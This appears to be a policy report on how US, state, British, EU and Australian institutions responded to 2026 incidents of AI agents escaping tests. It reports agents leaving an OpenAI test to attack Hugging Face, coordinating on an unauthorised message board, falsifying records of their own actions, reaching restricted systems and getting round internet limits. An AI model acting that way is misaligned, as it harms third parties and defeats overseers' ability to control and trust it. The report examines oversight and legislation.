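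## How did governments react to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

ChatGPT, R1 and Mythos got governments' attention because of their capabilities, but in the summer of 2026 governments had to react to actions that AI agents had already taken.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when hundreds of agents left the test and attacked Hugging Face. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of the episode on August 26. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined, agents falsified records of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

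Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models, too, had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic's cases went back to April. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The known harm was small, mainly unauthorised access and the work of investigating it. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone or cut off an essential service.

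### Escaped agents or poor security?

Thubron writes in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that some sceptics blamed sloppy engineering, since OpenAI had told its models to look for complex ways to break into systems and had then failed to contain them. Other sceptics thought the story was a publicity stunt for both companies.

The publicity theory is hard to reconcile with the outside review and the admissions from OpenAI's competitors. The engineering explanation is probably right but incomplete. A better-built test would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company, and developers will need to contain far more capable models.

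The explanation officials accept affects what they think the law should do. If the incidents were ordinary security failures, existing laws on hacking and faulty products might be enough. If they were early signs of systems that people can't control, governments may need the power to inspect models and shut them down before anyone gets hurt. American politicians were divided roughly between these two views.

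### A shutdown bill in two days

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

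The bill would cover a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to Thubron, an incident would occur if a model resisted an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, pursued an unintended goal outside controlled testing, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 15 days to report an incident. It could appeal against a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

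A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the smaller maximum fine would exceed that income. But a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time.

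The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and partly involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's computers, but the wording is open to dispute. The reporting deadline would also have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed its role about a week after the attack. Under the revenue test, a dangerous new model would escape the rules because it had no earnings in the previous year, unless officials treat a company's successive models as one system.

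Two days is very little time to write a bill this detailed, so Lieu and Moran had probably been working on it already. Their announcement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, also gave the June export controls on Anthropic's models as a reason for the bill, alongside the OpenAI attack. The attack seems to have given them a good moment to introduce the bill, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

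### The bill that came first

Two other House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It goes further but is less of a response to the attack. They had published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, and it already required large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to a committee that handles its subject, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

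The bill would require developers of frontier models to publish basic facts about their models and write plans for handling severe risks. They would also have to undergo outside audits and report safety incidents, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that a new under secretary of commerce could license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for a company that refused. Because this power covers development, it is better suited than the Kill Switch Act to an attack that began in a laboratory.

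The main dispute was over the June draft's proposed three-year override of state laws on how companies develop AI models. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to it. Lieu and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

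This argument continued after the Hugging Face attack, but the election changed it. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses, Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws but let states keep stricter ones. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

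### Warning shots and a recess

More proposals followed in September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Two House members from different parties proposed that a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, and cited Hugging Face as the reason.

On September 15, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House, including Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan, asked the leaders of both parties to move faster. They called the incidents "warning shots" and wrote that Congress might not receive another. They also argued that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing which incidents to disclose, MeriTalk reports. The next day, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

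Johnson had already said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House recessed that week until after the election. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained that Congress was repeating the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm.

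The Senate held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that people often can't supervise agents in detail because the agents now work so fast and do so much, so companies use AI to monitor them. He asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for the harm their agents cause, as manufacturers do for faulty products. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the senators did not agree on what to do next.

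Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act about a week later. It would extend the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it had reason to know its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This standard is less strict than Hawley's comparison with faulty products suggests, because a careful developer could escape liability. But it fits the OpenAI case well. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability, so a court would mainly have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable.

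Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without officials having to understand the technology. But it works mainly against harms a company can survive and pay for. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so Wiener's point about underdeterrence applies.

| Bill | Trigger | Main powers | Penalties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face attack and the June export controls | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In a House committee; Lieu wanted a vote before January |
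| FRONTIER Act | June draft, before the Hugging Face attack | Audits and incident reports; Commerce could suspend development | Civil or criminal penalties for defying the government | In a House committee; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hugging Face and similar attacks | Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop hacking by agents | Damages, criminal liability and possible prison for executives | Announced in October; not law |

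Three Senate Democrats led by Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Members of both parties supported action but wanted different things. Hawley distrusted government rules that AI companies might help write, Lieu wanted officials to have emergency powers, and Trahan wanted routine audits. A single law could accommodate all three positions, but someone would have to persuade their supporters to combine them, and congressional leaders left little time for that.

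### From "hoax" to accord

President Trump didn't think new laws were necessary. On September 14, he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that new restrictions could help China.

Two weeks later, Trump nevertheless signed an agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), the companies promised stronger internal controls, outside safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

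On October 4, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Under its charter, companies remain mainly responsible for managing risks, and officials are asked to improve the government's response under existing law, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. In an earlier television interview, Clayton had rejected a pause and said that product-liability and consumer-protection laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also thought falling behind would be riskier for the United States, because it would then be less able to deal with its adversaries' AI.

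On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it until mid-February to recommend what the government should do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. One of its leaders would also build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents.

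The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Until Congress passes a reporting law, however, officials have to rely on the companies' cooperation or find an existing law that applies.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on December 3 that the companies that signed the accord had agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They would also announce controls to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and have minimum standards in place by January 31. The promise about unexpected access is clearly a response to the summer's attacks.

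This is more specific than the testing promises that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023, but it has the same weakness. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, and each company hires its own auditor.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency expects the six companies to create an organisation that sets safety standards for their industry. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees an industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. But that body has thousands of members and an independent board, whereas the six AI companies would be defining safety for themselves. American nuclear companies inspected one another successfully after Three Mile Island, but they also had a regulator that could shut down a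 reactor, and the AI companies would have no equivalent.

Two other actions by the administration were weaker responses to the incidents than they can appear. On September 30, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. The Justice Department's AI task force, announced in November, mainly addresses a different problem from agents that attack companies without anyone wanting them to. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its purpose is to coordinate cases and protect American technology, mostly from misuse by foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters.

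The United States also took a small step with China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Like the notification agreement after Chernobyl, it covers what governments tell each other after something goes wrong and does not restrict what companies build. Still, it shows that the two countries can discuss AI safety while they compete.

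### The companies slow down, briefly

AI companies imposed some restrictions on themselves sooner than governments did. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic suspended some cyber tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After another agent got around internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably followed its instructions' limits in tests.

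In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of development and let independent evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate internationally. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said they agreed.

But by mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all gone back to releasing more capable models, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI did begin to let some outside evaluators in, and Amodei published a second essay on what an AI law should contain, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. The pauses show that companies can stop work when they are worried, but that they decide for themselves when to start again.

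Some politicians doubted the companies' motives. Hawley objected to proposals that he said would exempt the companies from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a role in writing the rules. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements tend to raise prices and keep out new rivals. Amodei's proposal could conflict with that law because it would require companies to coordinate a slowdown. Congress could set the pace of AI development instead, but it showed no sign of doing so.

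Trump was suspicious for a different reason than Hawley, who feared that the rules would protect AI companies. Trump said the rules could bankrupt the companies, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for such regulation. Both objections can't be right about the same rule, but each gives politicians a reason to ignore warnings from the people who understand the technology best. Warnings from independent investigators, like those METR and Redwood gave in August, can be harder to dismiss. But METR also works with the companies it studies and needs their cooperation to get access.

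### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Australia opened an inquiry after the Medicare breach. The country had more reason than most to react, because the agent had entered a public service that nearly everyone there uses. It also had less to lose from strict rules, since it has no leading AI company. But Australia can't easily control how OpenAI tests models in the United States. Australian law can punish a company after a breach or set conditions for selling AI in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere.

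Britain responded mainly by testing. In September, its AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that the summer's behaviour was not a one-off, although companies normally release models with those safeguards on. The government's AI policy update that month listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator, though it was mainly concerned with other threats to people's rights.

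Before they knew about the attack, European Union legislators had already agreed to postpone the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments took effect on July 27, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The EU had less need for a new law than the United States, because its AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

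None of the three adopted a major new law on AI agents in these months. This suggests that the slow American response was not entirely due to Trump or to AI companies' influence in Washington. Ordinary legislation takes longer than five months in most democracies, even when politicians agree on it.

### How much did the incidents change?

The times below run from July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

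| Level of response | What the US government did | Time taken | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Kill Switch Act introduced; later a Senate hearing | 2 days; 10 weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Voluntary commitments | White House accord | 10 weeks | The incidents, public alarm and the companies' calls for a slowdown |
| A new public body | Super Intelligence Force, at first for 120 days | 11 weeks | The same pressures, and competition with China |
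| Binding rules | None by early December | More than 19 weeks | |
| Enforcement | FTC investigation, with no known penalty | Began before the disclosure | Not the Hugging Face attack |

The incidents quickly got Congress's attention, but the White House accord is harder to attribute to them. Trump did little in public for two months after OpenAI's disclosure. He acted only after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction and the heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown. The incidents probably helped cause both, so they may have influenced him indirectly. The coming election gave him another reason to show that he was doing something about AI.

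Surveys also suggest that the public wanted more regulation before the attack, though the attack may have made the subject more urgent for politicians. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The election may have improved the prospects of a law more than the incidents did. It gave control of Congress to the party more in favor of regulation and prompted Trahan's redraft. House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, from which he could push his shutdown bill.

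The incidents do seem to have led to a smaller change in Congress. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its chairs. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to respond quickly by finding out what happened and informing Congress. It has no legal powers, but it could give members better information for reacting to the next incident.

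The American government had reacted faster to a company's announcement of what Mythos could do than it did to real attacks by hundreds of agents. Officials met with banks on the day of the announcement, and the government imposed export controls on the model's successor, Mythos 5, within ten weeks. One reason for the difference is that officials thought they already had a law to use against foreign access to Mythos 5, but they had no such law for an American company that lost control of its own test. The government's dispute with Anthropic may also have made it more willing to act.

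Another case from the autumn suggests that the government moves faster when it sees a threat from China. On October 29, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had linked a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, to Chinese intelligence. Within 18 days, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it imposed trade restrictions on Megaspeed. Leaders of both parties also supported adding limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues describe. Congress had debated chip controls for years, so officials had proposals ready and laws to apply. But the contrast suggests that the administration opposed rules it thought would slow down American companies, rather than new AI rules in principle.

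### Would a different victim have mattered?

Some people who want stricter AI rules think the Hugging Face attack had little effect because of who the victim was. Most voters have never used Hugging Face, and one AI company breaking into another can sound like a private dispute. Hugging Face also worked with OpenAI to investigate the breach, whereas a hospital or airport might have sued. A trial would have made the facts public, and people who missed an operation or a flight would have had a reason to follow it.

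Politicians seem to recognise this. MeriTalk reports that Hawley, arguing for his liability bill, talked about an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank, although no agent was known to have crashed an emergency room. The Colonial Pipeline attack, which left drivers queuing for petrol, is a real example of the same effect.

The Medicare breach partly tested the argument, because the victim was a public health service. The breach led to an inquiry, but patients didn't lose treatment, so it is better evidence of how much it matters who owns a system than of how visible suffering affects the response.

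Events in November were closer to the imagined case and show why its effects are hard to predict. Within about a week, a fault halted American air travel, JPMorgan Chase had problems with some banking services, and Microsoft's email failed. Many people had good reason to wonder whether AI was involved. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computers and said the failures were not connected to cyberattacks. That week, a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to Clayton about a separate case in which they said rogue AI had disrupted banking, and asked for better defences and security standards for AI agents. When computers fail this often for ordinary reasons, an attack by an AI agent could look like another outage until investigators find the cause.

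A clear attack on an American hospital would probably have helped the bills on liability and incident reporting. Trump and Clayton say that existing law is adequate, which would be harder to defend to the families of patients who had died. But Congress might also respond by paying for better hospital security or by giving defenders more capable AI, neither of which would restrain the companies that develop it. Trump could still use his argument about China to oppose a slowdown.

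## Which institutions change the response?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but California's law had been in force for six months. Lawmakers in both places had seen the same technology and heard the same warnings, but they differed in how many people had to agree before they could act.

### Why Congress is slower than a state

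A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a law. A bill in Congress must normally pass committees in both chambers, a vote of the whole House, and a Senate where 41 of 100 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The president can then veto it. If a bill had an independent 80% chance of surviving each of five stages, its chance of becoming law would be about 33%.

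The 2026 election removed some of these obstacles. Lau and colleagues put Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. They will still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

But Trump can't veto a hearing or a subpoena. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* points out that Democrats could hold hearings and open investigations even if legislation stalls. The election may therefore lead to more information about AI companies before any rules for them.

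States have governors and committees too, but one party often controls the whole process, as Democrats do in California and New York. A governor also isn't responsible for national security, so the fear of losing to China has less influence on state policy.

### What three states passed

California's first attempt still failed at a veto point. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it would have regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

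Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended that companies disclose more about safety. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
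| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or major damage, keep the ability to shut models down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

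SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so Newsom's complaint about size can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The main change was that SB 53 dropped the general duty to prevent harm, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Hochul's negotiators also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. In both states, the bill had to be weakened considerably to get the governor's signature.

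SB 53 is still useful because a company that breaks the promises in its published framework now breaks the law, whereas companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made to President Biden in 2023. But each company writes its own framework, and a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private expert bodies to certify AI developers that met the bodies' safety standards. This could bring in expertise that a state government lacks. It could also weaken the standards, because developers would prefer the least demanding certifier.

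Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. Three large states had therefore acted before AI agents attacked a real company. Concern had been growing since ChatGPT's release, and the sponsors kept introducing revised bills until a governor signed one.

### The attempts to override the states

Preemption means that a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place.

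Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worked out a five-year version with some exceptions. Blackburn then abandoned it, partly because she feared for a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who wanted preemption gained nothing by voting to keep a provision that was going to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

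In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal framework to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the order asked Congress "to get our act together" on preemption, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

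In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These aims have little to do with catastrophic risk. By December 4, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether a federal law should override the states.

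The veto points that stopped Congress from regulating AI had therefore also stopped it from cancelling state regulation. They tend to preserve the status quo, which from 2026 included SB 53.

State laws can also push Congress to act, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. Lieu used this preference as a bargaining point in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), asking the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation from 17 states or from Congress. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that state laws were one reason she had become more optimistic about a federal law.

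State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions, and the Cato Institute objects that a state law on model development can affect the whole country, because a company won't build a separate model for California. People in Texas would then live under rules made by politicians they can't vote out. This objection is stronger against a ban on certain models than against SB 53, which mostly requires a few large companies to publish information that Texans can read too. It also supports a federal standard more than it supports the 2025 proposal, which would have left both Californians and Texans without one.

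### Who gets to write the bill?

AI affects trade, defence, health, energy and crime, and Congress has a committee for each. A committee chair who controls part of a subject can bargain over any bill about it, but loses that influence if another committee takes over.

In February 2025, Obernolte was pushing for a House select committee on AI, a panel set up for a particular subject, often for a limited time. He told Axios (2025) that the existing committees feared he wanted to take their jurisdiction, which he denied.

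That December, House Democrats tried to avoid the problem by setting up a party commission on AI. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2025), the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, and her counterpart on Energy and Commerce automatically became co-chairs. Including the existing committee leaders made the commission easier to accept, but it could not send a bill to the House floor.

The idea of a select committee returned in September 2026, as worry about AI spread through Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that House Democrats were considering one if they won the election, though earlier working groups had produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. After the election, incoming committee leaders who wanted to protect their own jurisdictions lobbied Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, according to Lau and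 colleagues.

The Senate had the same argument. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement in the contest for party leader and asked both candidates to back a select committee on AI. He complained that a working group formed three years earlier hadn't led to enough progress. The group's 2024 report had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it.

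WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that one candidate, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz, the outgoing chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1, and he hadn't said whether he would create the panel.

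The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the danger from AI systems that automate AI research is urgent enough to justify a joint committee. One committee could build expertise and hear all the evidence. But if it couldn't send bills to the floor, it would still depend on the standing committee chairs it had offended.

A select committee can succeed without that power if it works with committees that have it. The leaders of the House panel on competition with China wrote the 2024 bill to force the sale of TikTok and sent it through the Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved it unanimously. It became law within two months. Both parties already distrusted TikTok's Chinese owner, so the example shows that committees can overcome their rivalry when members agree on the policy, but members don't yet agree on AI.

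The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of members formed in November 2026, avoids the rivalry because it takes no authority from anyone. It began with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, according to Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Besides briefing Congress after incidents, it plans to write and endorse bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and raise public awareness of AI safety. It also gives members outside the responsible committees a way to influence AI policy, though a committee chair can ignore any bill it supports.

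### What Europe gained by legislating early

The European Union could respond to the summer's attacks without a new committee or law. Its AI Act, adopted two years earlier, gave the European Commission powers over general-purpose models starting on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in them. The Commission can demand information from developers, test their models, order them to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

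Early legislation worked less well for the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. Companies were supposed to comply with most of these rules from August 2026, but the European bodies that write technical standards had fallen behind, so many companies couldn't know exactly what to do. European leaders had also become more worried about competing with the United States and China. The EU postponed most of the rules by 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028.

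This delay barely weakens protection against catastrophe, because the rules for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place. Enacting the delay also took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, because the European Parliament and the member governments both had to agree. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day. Laws that many institutions can block take longer to pass and to repeal.

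The two parts of the AI Act suggest that it is easier to give a regulator powers early than to write detailed rules early. A legislature can grant the power to inspect models without knowing what the next model will do. If it fixes the details of a checklist for hiring software years ahead, it may have to delay or rewrite them.

Broad powers leave companies unsure how officials will use them. Officials may also decide not to use them at all, especially when the companies are American and the US government is threatening to retaliate against European technology rules. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how much the Commission could do about an attack that begins inside an American laboratory.

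### Why Britain tests models but has no frontier law

Britain has fewer veto points than the United States. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, and Labour has had a large majority since July 2024. Its election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill to create them.

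A government that faces few veto points can act easily if it wants to, but Labour's priorities changed after it took office. It came to see AI as a source of economic growth, and in January 2025 it adopted a plan to attract data centres and AI companies. Trump returned to power the same month, and ministers didn't want a dispute with his administration over rules that would fall mainly on American firms. The bill also got caught up in a separate fight over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books and music.

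The UK's AI Security Institute was politically easy to create. The prime minister could set it up without a new law, and its first £100 million was a small sum for the Treasury. Companies could see some benefit in its tests, and it had no power to block their products.

The institute is also useful to governments that don't care much about catastrophe. Whittlestone, a policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the ability to monitor AI also helps a government spot new uses for it and defend against foreign threats. This helps explain why the British and American institutes both survived changes of government that were bad for other safety policies.

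The same features limit what Britain can do with the results. If the institute found that a new model was dangerous, it could warn the developer and ministers, but ministers have no frontier AI law that would let them stop the release. Companies could also refuse to give the institute access to their next model. A law might make access more secure, but it could also lead companies that now cooperate to share only what the law requires.

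### What experts add when something happens

Expert bodies mainly save governments time. Without the British institute's three years of test results, ministers would have had to choose between Anthropic's account of Mythos and the one given by its critics.

The American counterpart, CAISI, has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. The finding was useful, and it suited an administration that wanted customers to choose American AI. A testing body that depends on the government's goodwill may find it easier to publish bad results for a rival country's models than for its own country's.

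Congress has little technical help of its own. In 1995, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He concluded that Congress should partner with the companies. An alternative is to hire experts who don't work for the companies, as Britain did.

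Tests before release wouldn't have revealed the Hugging Face attack, which began during the developer's own testing. Officials need incident reporting to learn of such attacks. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten House members noted OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report it later.

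SB 53 may not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified records might count, but lawyers could still be disputing this after the 15-day reporting deadline. A definition that depends on injuries will exclude many near misses, which are the events aviation investigators learn most from.

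### Preparing for the wrong emergency

An incident report is useful only if the government that receives it can act on it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that reporting laws in Europe, California and New York assume that officials can find the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. None of these laws creates all three abilities.

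They also warn against preparing only for the crisis that seems most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country planned for it. COVID-19 then spread through people who had no symptoms, which the plans hadn't anticipated. American planners made a similar mistake after the attacks of 2001. Of the 15 scenarios they used to decide what emergency services needed, 12 involved terrorism.

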